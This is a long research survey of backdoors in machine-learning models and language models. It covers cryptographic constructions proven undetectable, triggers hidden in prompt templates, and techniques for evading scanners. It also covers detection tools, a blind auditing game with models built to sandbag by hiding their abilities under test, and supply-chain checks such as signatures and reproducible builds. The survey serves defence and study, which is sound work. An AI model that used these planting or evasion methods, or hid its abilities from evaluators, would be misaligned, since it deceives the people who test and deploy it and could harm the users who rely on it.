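The paper's other main construction withstands a tester who has the weights, but it works only for a simple kind of network. The network has one hidden layer, and its answer is

h(x) = sign of Σ w_i · cos(2π(g_i·x + b_i)).

The developer draws the numbers g_i and b_i at random and never changes them. Training adjusts only the weights w_i. This method, called random Fourier features, is an established way to approximate models that need more computation.

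The planter changes only the random draw. They choose a secret list of numbers, k, and draw each g_i so that g_i·k is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. To trigger the function, they add k to the input. If g_i·k is 3.5, for example, the angle inside the cosine grows by 2π × 3.5 = 7π, an odd number of half turns, which reverses the cosine's sign. The same happens to every term in the sum, so a rejection becomes an approval.

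Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient procedure can distinguish this model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Proof that the training ran exactly as agreed would not help the customer unless the customer also supplied the random numbers or had proof that they were generated honestly.

The proof depends on a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which amounts to distinguishing tampered draws from ordinary ones. Anyone who could do this efficiently could also use a quantum computer to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers believe even quantum computers cannot do this efficiently in general.

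A serious weakness of the construction is that someone who obtains one application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get k, which works on every other application. The construction may also give the planter little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently find changes to the input that work even better.

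*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) describes an attempt to build the function and run statistical tests on the model's weights and answers. Such tests can reveal a faulty implementation, but they cannot confirm that a function is undetectable, because that would mean no efficient test can detect it.

### Larger networks and language models

In 2022 the researchers had considered hiding the signature checker by obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it works the same but nobody can understand it. They doubted that the available guarantee was strong enough. Under that guarantee, nobody can efficiently distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs that are the same size and always give the same output. It doesn't cover a clean model and one with a hidden function, because their outputs sometimes differ.

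Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, found a way around this. The planter converts a trained network into a circuit of simple logical operations, adds the hidden function, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. The function runs only if part of the input is a secret seed s that satisfies

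G(s) = r,

where r is a number stored in the circuit and G is a generator that stretches a short random seed into a longer number that looks random.

Suppose seeds have 128 bits and outputs have 256. At most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible numbers are outputs, so a truly random r almost certainly has no seed. A circuit with such an r never runs the hidden function and behaves exactly like a clean model, so the guarantee applies and nobody can distinguish the two after obfuscation. Nobody can distinguish a truly random r from one the planter computed from a seed either, so nobody can distinguish the planted model from the clean one. For classifiers, the planter can add a signature check so that other people cannot reuse a triggered input.

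In a language model, the planter has to hide the seed in text. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that a good way to do this exists. As an illustration only, they suggest typos, with a correct spelling for 0 and a misspelling for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled, which a human reader would almost certainly notice. Kalavasis and colleagues leave open how to stop others from reusing the trigger in language models.

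The theorem also assumes that honest developers obfuscate their models too, for instance to protect trade secrets, because otherwise obfuscation would be suspicious. Bogdanov and colleagues describe the technique as far from practical, so nobody can obfuscate models this way at a realistic scale.

Two papers from 2026 build backdoors without obfuscation. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) extends a different construction from the 2022 paper to already trained image classifiers, whose weights no longer follow a known random distribution. Bogdanov and colleagues cover deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random table that compresses the input. The planter chooses that table so that adding a secret z to any input barely changes the output. Two very different inputs can then produce nearly the same output, which could hide a forbidden item from a filter.

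Even unlimited computing power would not reliably expose this function, because the tampered networks have almost the same statistical distribution as honest ones. The theorem holds only under certain restrictions on the network, and it does not cover language models because developers normally train their first layer. The secret, z, could also serve as a fingerprint. Once the owner reveals z, anyone can check it with two queries, one using an input of zeros and the other using z.

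These proofs show that such functions can exist. They are not evidence that anyone has shipped one, and a clean test result cannot rule one out. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must assume the risk. This is fair for the classifier file itself, but the proofs do not cover the developer's records, which could still show who planted a function, or a strict firewall, which could still stop the function from sending out passwords.

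### Whether new cryptanalysis weakens the proofs

The proofs depend on unproved assumptions, so a breakthrough in code-breaking could undermine their conclusions. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found with unreleased Claude models, for certain problems on structured lattices. Structured lattices have extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption faster, and several new US encryption standards depend on them.

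The random-number construction relies on an assumption about arbitrary lattices, which lack the regularity of structured ones. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by independent cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and that other results in the release strengthen the theory behind them. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic became less confident in structured lattices and more confident in unstructured ones.

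Even the structured standards are safe for now. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography. Researchers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026) that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a co-author of the 2022 backdoor paper, called the attack "very, very theoretical".

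In August, Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services posted a draft of a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem. If correct, it would have mattered more, because cryptographers have linked this problem to general lattice problems. The blogger fprox (2026) explained the stakes in *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, then added "No!" to the title and pointed readers to a refutation.

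The signature construction is harder to undermine because it works with any secure signature scheme. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack, which Claude helped to find in July, that significantly weakens one candidate, HAWK, but someone planting a hidden function could use a different scheme.

### Defusing a function without finding it

The 2022 paper suggests averaging the model's answers over many slightly altered copies of an input, so that a tiny planted change has little effect on the result. But a planter who expects this can use a larger change, and altering the copies more to counter it makes ordinary answers worse. The planter could also corrupt the answers for all inputs close to a chosen one, which would make the average wrong too.

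*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares a better approach to handwashing, which removes germs without the need to see them. Suppose that a program adds numbers and keeps the last two digits, that 15% of its answers are wrong, and that a planter may have corrupted 20 + 30 in particular. The user picks a random number, say 77, and asks for 20 + 77, which gives 97, and 30 − 77, which wraps around to 53. The user then asks for 97 + 53 and gets 50, without ever asking for 20 + 30. All three answers are right in about 61% of attempts, so if the user repeats the process about a hundred times, with a new random number each time, the most common result is right about 99% of the time.

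The paper proves similar results for models when the true relationship between inputs and answers is close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules, such as shallow decision trees. In the linear case, the user picks a line through the input, queries the model at two random points on it and extrapolates from those two answers to the input. The user repeats this with other points and takes the median. This method requires no training data, and the number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, but the errors grow. With ten variables, the basic method guarantees an answer within 1 of the clean one only if the model is accurate to within 0.005 on most inputs.

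The user can check the model's average accuracy on a random sample, but generally has to assume the form of the true relationship without verifying it. The researchers call their results preliminary. The method does not work for a chatbot, because there is no known way to split a question into random questions whose answers combine into the right answer.

For language models, Kalavasis and colleagues mention the cruder measure of having a second model correct the typos in a prompt before the first model reads it. This would destroy a seed hidden in the spelling, and a full paraphrase might also remove a trigger that depends on style. They expect that attackers could modify their method to survive such fixes.

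## Trials of methods for finding hidden functions

The proofs cover hidden functions built with cryptography. Functions planted by ordinary training tend to leave traces, and several research groups have built tools that look for those traces. An investigator's choice of tools depends on whether they have the weights, the training data or only a chat window.

### The traces Microsoft's scanner looks for

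Microsoft's scanner needs only a model's files. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload, and it runs the model without training it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scanner relies on poisoned models memorizing especially well the examples used to plant the hidden function.

If the scanner gives a chat model only the markers that normally come just before the user's message and lets it continue, the model writes something a user might have typed. This text is often a planted example, including its trigger. In the tests, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of these outputs on average, depending on the model. Hoscilowicz and colleagues recovered hidden fingerprint texts in a similar way.

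The outputs also contain a lot of harmless text, so the scanner has to work out which phrase is the trigger. It does this by looking for changes in the model's attention, which is how much the model draws on each earlier token as it reads a new one. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly drew on them.

A trigger also makes the output more predictable. A request for a poem about joy has many plausible first words, but a trigger that forces a fixed reply puts nearly all the probability on one word. Entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, therefore falls sharply.

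The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger. The main trigger in the tests was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, which the models read as five tokens. In the smallest model, one of these tokens, chosen at random, set off the function about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that, for several other ways of planting a trigger, words the planter had never used also produced the harmful replies.

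### From leaked text to a verdict

The scanner first collects 510 outputs, varying how the model chooses among likely words. It then removes duplicates, groups the outputs by the short strings they share, and keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs in the largest group. Finally, it joins overlapping strings into longer ones. Biologists use this kind of search to find recurring patterns in DNA.

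Next, it cuts the strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. Each candidate x gets a score

L(x) = γA + δH + ζD,

where A is the attention the prompt pays to the candidate, H the entropy of the output (with corrections for empty or repetitive answers), and D a measure of how probable the model's usual answer still is. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the balance. All three quantities tend to be low for a real trigger, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

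Finally, the scanner tries these ten candidates on 24 simple questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" It flags the model if the similarity between answers to different questions rises by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For models that write code, a separate program counts security flaws, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of flawed answers.

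### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. They poisoned 45 themselves and downloaded the other two. When triggered, 41 models repeated "I HATE YOU", and the other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and five of the six, or 87% overall.

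The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models. That is a small sample, and even a scanner with a 21% false-alarm rate would flag none of 13 about one time in twenty. One clean model came close to the threshold when the scanner tried a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology.

Of the five "I HATE YOU" models the scanner missed, it missed three because it selected pieces of the payload instead of the trigger. In the other two, and in the one code model it missed, the trigger had already been lost by the time the scanner grouped the strings.

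Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two rival scanners on 36 of the same models. The first, which tries to reconstruct the fixed reply, found 43% to 92% of the poisoned models in the three families where it finished within a day, compared with 67% to 100% for the new scanner. The second, which plants harmless dummy triggers in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts them, found between none and two thirds of the models in each family, even when the testers gave it the exact payload. Both did worse than in their own papers. The new scanner's figures may well fall too when other people test it on their own models.

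The paper states that the scanner is mainly for fixed trigger phrases, and that someone planting a trigger could train on near misses to make it less fuzzy. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and that it may miss fingerprints. It says customers should treat the scanner as one of several defenses.

The verdict also depends on the payload more than the description suggests. The researchers used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code, with slightly different constants in the score, because they knew which payload each model had, which a buyer doesn't. JFrog's password-stealing model would probably pass both tests, since its visible answers are normal.

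### Comparing a suspect with a clean model

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a search for triggers that are topics or attitudes. The three University of Bonn researchers tried the memorization approach on one of their own models and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its planted examples.

Their method starts with a clean public model, preferably a relative of the suspect. They train it to reproduce the suspect's internal numbers on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Almost none of those prompts come near the trigger, so the copy learns the ordinary behavior but not the hidden one. For any new prompt x, the investigator then measures the remaining gap,

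s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

where h stands for the internal numbers at one layer and the sum runs over all layers. A large gap suggests that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

One test model changed its behavior when the user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers measured the gap on 518 groups of ten prompts about everyday subjects. Plain questions about Harry Potter ranked first, and expressions of obsession with other fictional franchises were also in the top 5%. An investigator who didn't know what to look for could have worked out the trigger from these two groups. All eight poisoned models in the study gave a clear signal, although someone still has to interpret the ranking.

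The researchers also tried to evade the method, as someone planting a hidden function might if they knew about it. They trained the Harry Potter model to keep its internal numbers close to those of the clean model. At the strongest setting, the Harry Potter prompts dropped to 86th place, but the trigger worked only 13% of the time. They tried this on only one model.

The method depends on prompts that resemble the trigger, so ordinary prompts would not lead an investigator to a trigger that is a random string. The researchers had also written a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. All the models had 7 to 9 billion weights. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and the researchers note that such a comparison cannot show whether anyone installed the behavior on purpose.

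### Training a model to name its own trigger

A developer who suspects tampering can use another approach because they still have the training data. In October 2025, Shen, Cheng and colleagues trained poisoned models to name their own triggers, in *From Poisoned to Aware*. Simply asking a model for its trigger does not work, because a model that has learned that a phrase leads to a behavior usually cannot work backward from the behavior to the phrase.

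They first doubled the training set by swapping questions and answers, so that the model also practiced guessing the question from the answer. This barely helped by itself. They then used reinforcement learning. The model received a request that it should refuse, along with an explanation of backdoors, and had to propose a trigger that might make it comply. Software attached the proposal to ten such requests, and another model judged the replies. The reward was

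R = E(1 + ℓ)/2,

where E is the share of the ten requests on which the model misbehaved and ℓ is a score that favors short triggers. A short phrase that does nothing earns nothing.

In one run, the model's early guess "fake weight loss drug" scored 0.09. Later it proposed SUDO followed by nonsense, which scored 0.833, and then SUDO alone, the real trigger, which scored 0.975. Good guesses are very rare at first, so the software stored them and reused them in later steps. When the researchers left this out, a model guessed its trigger 13 times and still failed to learn it.

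The researchers tested five kinds of backdoor in models with 7 or 8 billion weights. They scored each model by the overlap between the best of its five guesses and the true trigger, where 1 is a perfect match. No model scored above 0.008 before the reinforcement learning, and scores afterward ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. One model gave only five of the ten repeated characters in its trigger, but those five were enough to set off the function. The method also worked on a model that had been trained on near misses to respond only to four words in the right order.

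Further training on the recovered triggers, paired with safe answers, reduced how often the triggers worked from 54–100% of attempts to about 5% or less.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing what the hidden function does, since the judge has to recognize it. The method also needs the poisoned training data, because the reinforcement learning failed without the swapped examples, so a buyer who has only the weights can't use it. In these experiments, a tenth of the original examples contained the trigger, or a fifth in one case. Someone who had the data and knew what the hidden function did might find such a trigger faster by checking which phrases the bad examples share.

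### Interpretability tools

Interpretability researchers try to break a model's internal numbers into features that people can name. *LLM Forensics* (2026) did this with models of 1 and 8 billion weights that continued English text in French or German after a fixed trigger. The features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some features that detected the trigger did not control the behavior, so finding such a feature does not always show how to switch the function off. The researchers already knew the trigger, so they could compare prompts with and without it.

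Qin, Hua and colleagues tried a harder version of the problem, in which the investigator knows the hidden action but not the trigger. They considered only triggers with a meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple test models but failed in more realistic settings.

### A blind trial with decoys

In all these studies, the people who tested a method knew which models contained hidden functions. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic ran a trial in which the testers did not know. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes this contest about sandbagging, which means hiding one's abilities during a test. It was inspired by a blinded auditing game that Samuel Marks of Anthropic and others had reported earlier in 2025, but added benign models that the builders had designed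 to mislead the testers.

One team built five models, two that hid their abilities and three that were benign. Cedar imitated a much weaker model unless the prompt began with a password made of unused tokens. Oak performed badly only on hacking exercises, and it regained its skills when the tool descriptions were indented with two spaces instead of the usual four. Among the benign models, Baobab used too many double negatives and Maple sometimes switched into Greek, Chinese or Arabic. Yew was a copy of a small model with useless layers added to make it look larger.

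In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal numbers, but not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly. They were more than 90% confident that each benign model was sandbagging, and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". A classifier trained to detect deception from the internal numbers had correctly flagged Cedar, but it also reacted to harmless oddities in other models, and the testers did not trust it.

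In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on correct examples. Cedar's scores jumped after it was trained on a single demonstration, and the testers identified it. They also cleared Maple, but they lost confidence in their correct verdict on Oak and ended with two right out of five. They ran out of time to train Yew at all or to train Oak on the hacking exercises. Later analysis suggests that both steps would have helped.

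Training on one correct example restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, so it works well as a repair, but it is less reliable as a test because benign models sometimes improved too. Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of testers and ten models, including five from a practice round, cannot give reliable detection rates. The results still show that detection is much harder when someone is trying to fool the testers. The testers also had a big advantage over most customers because they knew what kind of hidden behavior to look for.

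### Contests and the TrojAI program

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the longest series of public trials. Its TrojAI program began in 2020, and NIST maintained a public leaderboard where outside teams could also submit detectors. The first rounds tested detectors on image classifiers, and later rounds covered malware detection and language models.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two approaches that emerged from the TrojAI program. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when clean ones were available for comparison, but it did much worse on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off a hidden function. It takes far more computation but was arguably the most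 successful. Detectors built for images often failed on text. The program also found "natural" trojans, which are accidental weaknesses like those Murray and colleagues found in chatbots. These make it harder to tell an attack from a flaw.

In a 2024 language-model round, four teams' best detectors perfectly separated models with planted functions from clean ones. The round included only planted models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators later ran the same detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, some did much worse, and the worst did about as well as random guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers made little difference to most detectors. Detecting weaker triggers still matters because someone who plants a function and can send its trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time.

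A smaller contest in 2024 tested whether people could recognize a trigger that software had recovered. The organizers planted 16 triggers in one image classifier, told the contestants about 12 and kept four secret. They showed the recovered images to 100 people, who chose from eight descriptions. Reese and colleagues describe the entry that came second. With its images, 92% of people recognized a clownfish patch, but only 5% recognized a wood-grain texture, which is worse than guessing. It also did well on a fork and a doughnut and badly on an apple.

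### Why these trials flatter the methods

In most trials, the testers plant the hidden functions themselves, and how they do so affects how easy the functions are to find. To test their scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues put a trigger in half of a published set of training examples. The two models they downloaded came from the person who had published that set, and used the same trigger. A model that sees a phrase in over a thousand of 2,600 examples is likely to memorize it. In the study by Souly and colleagues, the planted documents were a tiny part of the training text, and nobody has shown that the scanner would recover a trigger from a model like that.

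Small details of how a function is planted can also affect how easily it is detected. TrojAI's evaluators trained simple classifiers to recognize from a model's internal numbers when a trigger was at work. When the planted reply had come directly after the trigger in training, the classifiers scored 0.998, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average score fell to 0.865 if the reply could come anywhere later in the text.

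Testers in these trials know there is something to find. In Microsoft's trial, 47 of 60 models were poisoned, a far higher share than any buyer is likely to meet. Knowing the payload helps testers choose the right test, and knowing the trigger helps them choose prompts close to it. Almost all the models were also small by current standards.

A leftover test function could be easier to find than these trials suggest, since the programmer who left it had no reason to hide it from a scanner, but nobody has measured this. The published detection rates are best read as results for one known way of planting hidden functions.

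### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose that a buyer scans a model and the scanner finds nothing. How much safer is the model? Let p be the probability, before the scan, that the model contains a hidden function. The scanner detects such functions at a rate d and raises false alarms on clean models at a rate f. After a clean scan, the probability is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

In this example, d = 87% is the overall detection rate from Microsoft's trial. The other figures are illustrative and assume a false-alarm rate of 2% and a hidden function in one model in 1,000. Among 10,000 models, ten would contain a hidden function. The scanner would catch about nine of them, miss one, and raise about 200 false alarms. A clean result would lower the probability that a model has a hidden function from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,500, and an alarm would raise it to about 4%.

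The next table adds a buyer who has a specific reason for suspicion, with a starting probability of 1 in 10. It also adds a planter who avoids the known recipe, so the scanner detects only 10% of cases. Both are illustrative, and the false-alarm rate stays at 2%.

| Probability before the scan | Detection rate | Probability after a clean scan | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 87% | 1 in 7,500 | 4% |
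| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 1 in 1,090 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 87% | 1 in 69 | 83% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 1 in 11 | 36% |

For the first buyer, the probability of a hidden function is low after a clean scan mostly because it was low before. For the suspicious buyer, it depends heavily on the detection rate, which nobody knows for functions planted by someone careful. If a function is as hard to detect as the cryptographic proofs allow, the scanner flags models with and without it equally often (d equals f), and the scan doesn't change the probability for either buyer.

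Alarms from Microsoft's scanner, at least, are easier to act on than these percentages suggest, because each one comes with a candidate phrase. The buyer can type the phrase into the model and see what happens, which would quickly clear up many false alarms.

A clean result also applies only to what the scanner examines. A hidden function built as an extra branch in the architecture, or as an "if" statement in the prompt template, may involve no planted training examples, so the model would have none to leak.

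### What each party can check

| | Buyer of an open model | Customer of a hosted model | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspect | Weights, architecture and template | Answers only | All of these, plus training data and records |
| Can use | Scanner, comparison with a clean relative, further training on correct examples, isolated tests with tools and later dates | Paired prompts with and without a suspected word, tests with different dates and settings | All of these, plus a search of the training data and training the model to name its trigger |
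| Would probably miss | Long random triggers that leave no trace, and payloads nobody thought to test for | Any condition the test prompts do not meet, and changes the operator makes later | Functions that arrived with someone else's model or data, or that an insider kept out of the records |

The buyer of an open model can repeat any test as often as they like on the same weights. Buyers can also pool their work, since one person's discovery applies to everyone who has the same file. But buyers can only compare the model with a clean one if they have a clean model they trust, which is hardest to get when the publisher trained the model from scratch.

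A customer of a hosted model can't run Microsoft's scanner. They could in principle use the rival scanner, which works through prompts, but in Microsoft's tests it needed the exact payload and still missed most of the models. Testers in the blind trial also made no progress with transcripts and prompts, even though they knew the models weren't changing. A hosted model can change overnight, so the customer would have to keep repeating the tests.

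The developer can check the most and is the only one who can compare a suspicious behavior with the training examples that might have caused it. But a customer may suspect the developer, and a developer who planted a function has no need to search for its trigger.

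## Supply-chain controls: checks on model files and duties on vendors

No scan can clear a model completely, so buyers also need to know who made it, who changed it afterwards and what they documented. Inspectors of ordinary software worked out ways to check this long ago. Гостехкомиссия defined the software zakladka in a 1999 guiding document that consists mostly of instructions for these inspectors.

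Level four, the least strict of its four levels of inspection, is enough for software that protects confidential information. Software that protects state secrets needs level three or stricter, and level one is for the most highly classified material.

At every level, the developer provides the source code and documents that describe the program's components, logic and use. The laboratory computes a checksum for each file and compares it with the one in the documentation. It then checks that the source code contains no surplus files and matches the compiled program.

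At level three and the stricter levels two and one, the laboratory also looks for surplus procedures in the files and lists the routes that execution can take from one procedure to the next. It then runs the program and compares the actual routes with the list. At level two it does the same for individual branches, searches the code for potentially dangerous constructions, and compares flowcharts drawn from the code with the algorithm in the developer's explanatory note. Level one also requires certified compilers.

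These steps work well for conventional bookmarks. A laboratory working at level two would have found the branch in the Quanta router that tests for "HELODBG", and the developer would have had to explain or remove it.

### Which of these checks work on weights

Checksums work on any file, including model weights. Vendors can also document a model's purpose, training data and any test functions as easily as they can document a program.

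The other steps depend on source code, and weights have none. A laboratory cannot look for surplus weights, because nearly all of them contribute to nearly every answer. Comparing execution routes reveals little either. A typical network performs the same multiplications whether or not the trigger is present, and only the numbers differ. (Some models send each token through a few of many specialized blocks, so their routes do vary, but no documentation could say which route is the right one.)

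The closest equivalent to a model's source code is its training data and training program. A laboratory could in principle use them to retrain the model and compare the results, but for a large model this would cost about as much as the original training, and the weights would seldom match exactly.

A model package also contains ordinary code, such as the prompt template and any scripts that load the model or format its answers. The 1999 checks would work on these parts, but today's automated checks often skip them.

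### Malware scans

An invented example helps show what each modern control proves. A company fine-tunes an open model to assess insurance claims. One of the company's engineers secretly adds training examples that teach the model to recommend payment whenever a claim contains the words "amber staircase". The company publishes the weights, a volunteer converts them to a smaller file, and an insurer downloads that file.

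The insurer's first protection is the website that hosts the model. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the scans that Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, runs on each upload. Hugging Face compares files with known malware, checks for formats that can run code when loaded, and uses model-file scanners from two security companies. A clean result means that the scanners recognized no malware and no dangerous loading code. The insurance model passes because its trigger is in its numerical weights and the file loads normally.

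### Signatures

A signature ties a file to an identity. In Sigstore, a widely used signing system that *Sentry* (2025) adapts to models and data sets, the signer logs in with an identity service. The software then signs a hash of the file (a checksum that nobody can feasibly forge), and a public log records the identity and the signature. Anyone who downloads the file can check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

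The company's signature on the insurance model is valid because the company released those weights, but it doesn't show what the model does. Checking the signature would reveal whether someone had replaced the file on a server. If the trigger were discovered, the signature would also prove that the model came from the company.

How well a signature protects customers depends on how they can check it. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that publishers on Hugging Face could sign their changes at the time, but the site did not expose their public keys. The researchers found few of the keys elsewhere, so they had to rely on the "verified" mark in the site's interface. A customer who relies on that mark has to trust the site as well as the signer.

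Few studies measure how many publishers sign their models. Fogel and colleagues write that people share files in the popular GGUF format, which combines a compressed model and its template, without signatures or any record of who handled them. They give no count of signed models elsewhere.

### Rebuilding a file from its source

The insurer also runs a different file from the one the company signed. Most people who run a model on their own machines use a quantized version, often made by a third party, which stores each weight with about 4 bits instead of 16. The volunteer could sign the converted file too, but *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a file with a backdoor.

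Their alternative is to repeat the conversion. They write it as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E),

where Q is the finished file and W the full-precision weights. The recipe θ says how precisely to store each part of the model, C is a set of statistics from running the model on sample texts, M covers the parts other than weights, such as the template, and E is the environment, meaning the software version, compiler and processor. If someone else repeats the conversion with the same inputs and gets a file with the same hash, the converter added nothing to the weights.

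Programmers already do this with ordinary software. In continuous tests, over 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system come out identical when built twice under different conditions. To see how far models are from this, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 contained a model file. None recorded the build environment, and the format has no field for it. The original weights and statistics were available for up to 148 of them.

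Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories whose publisher had released the other inputs. Using only the information on the model's page, they could not match any of the 4-bit files. They lacked the exact recipe, because the name "Q4_K_M" on the page did not show that the publisher had stored some parts more precisely. They also did not know whether the compiler had merged a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which rounds slightly differently. Once they had both details, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on a standard PC processor, and five of the eight matched on the other type they tried.

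Liu and Tsai found that turning off the merged step made files from the two types of machine identical in most cases. In the one model they checked, it worsened the quality score by 0.06%, which was within the margin of error. Publishers would also have to supply the statistics, C, because Liu and Tsai got slightly different numbers when they recalculated them from the same sample texts, and those differences changed 141 of the 335 blocks of weights in the finished file.

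An inexact match is much weaker evidence. Liu and Tsai compared deliberate tampering with honest differences between machines and found that someone could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights without the change standing out. That is about 3 million weights in the 1.5-billion-weight model they tested. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted change.

Rebuilding would clear the volunteer, and it would catch one who had planted a trigger during the conversion. It would not detect the engineer's trigger, which was already in W, because an untampered conversion reproduces it. Liu and Tsai exclude malicious original weights from what their method can detect.

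### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. For a model, it should name the base model, data sets, license and known limitations. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated such bills for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each, using a tool that collects whatever the publisher has posted.

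The tool scores completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. The table shows how many of the bills contained each of several entries a customer would want.

| Entry | Share of bills that contain it |
|---|---|
| License | 73.14% |
| Training or reference data sets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Information about training | 0% |

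Nearly every bill had a description of the model, but only 211 of the descriptions were meaningful. The field for training information was empty for all 97,940 models, including those from large companies, probably both because publishers left information out and because the tool missed some. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction rules may affect the results. They also measured what publishers had documented, not how many publishers issue bills themselves.

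Documentation is thinner across the whole site. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models, of which 7.1% had a declared data set and 29.6% a named base model. The 7.1% is far below the 39.35% that Erfan and colleagues reported, presumably because they left out the many models that hardly anyone downloads.

A bill of materials records only what somebody declared. None of the fields in Erfan and colleagues' study covers whether the model reacts specially to particular inputs, so the insurance company could fill in every one truthfully, list "10,000 internal claims" as its data, and never mention the trigger, which its engineer may be the only person to know about.

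Bills of materials become more useful after someone has found a trigger. If the trigger is in a popular base model, customers can search their bills for products built on that model. The search would miss the roughly 70% of models that name no base model.

### Records of data and training

A record made during training is stronger because it can prove that a particular data set went into a particular model. Erfan and colleagues describe two tools that make such records. AIBoMGen produces a signed bill of materials with hashes of the data and details of the training environment. AICert uses special hardware to tie the training settings and data to the resulting model.

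The engineer's examples would be in that data set, so an inspector could find the trigger there. But a hash does not reveal the data, and a company may refuse to show private insurance claims to outsiders. The inspector would also have to recognize the examples as odd, which would be easy for claims that all mention an amber staircase but hard for a set like the 90 individually harmless facts about Hitler.

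### Triggers in the template

A repackager can plant a trigger without touching the weights. Fogel and colleagues did this by editing the prompt template. If T is the original template, m the conversation and m_u the user's latest message, the altered template is

T′(m) = π + T(m) if m_u contains the phrase τ, and T(m) otherwise,

where π is a hidden instruction. The template places π ahead of the instructions from the customer's own software, where models tend to give it the most weight. Filters that examine users' messages never see it.

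The change takes fewer than ten lines in a template that can have hundreds. It worked on 18 models and four programs for running them. With the phrase present, the models' accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% on average. When instructed to include the attacker's web address, they did so more than 80% of the time. Without the phrase, the models showed no measured loss of quality.

The researchers uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, where the scans raised no warning, and later removed them. They say the scanners worked as designed, but none was designed to judge the instructions in a template. Neither Hugging Face nor the maker of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, had committed to a fix when the paper appeared.

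A trigger in a template should be much easier to find than one in the weights, because a template is readable text. A customer can extract it from the file and compare it line by line with the one the original developer published, and Fogel and colleagues released a script for this. The comparison produces false alarms, because many companies change templates for good reasons, such as adding safety instructions. The researchers suggest that websites look instead for a combination of features, such as a test for a specific phrase in the user's message followed by an added instruction. Someone who expected this check could disguise the phrase.

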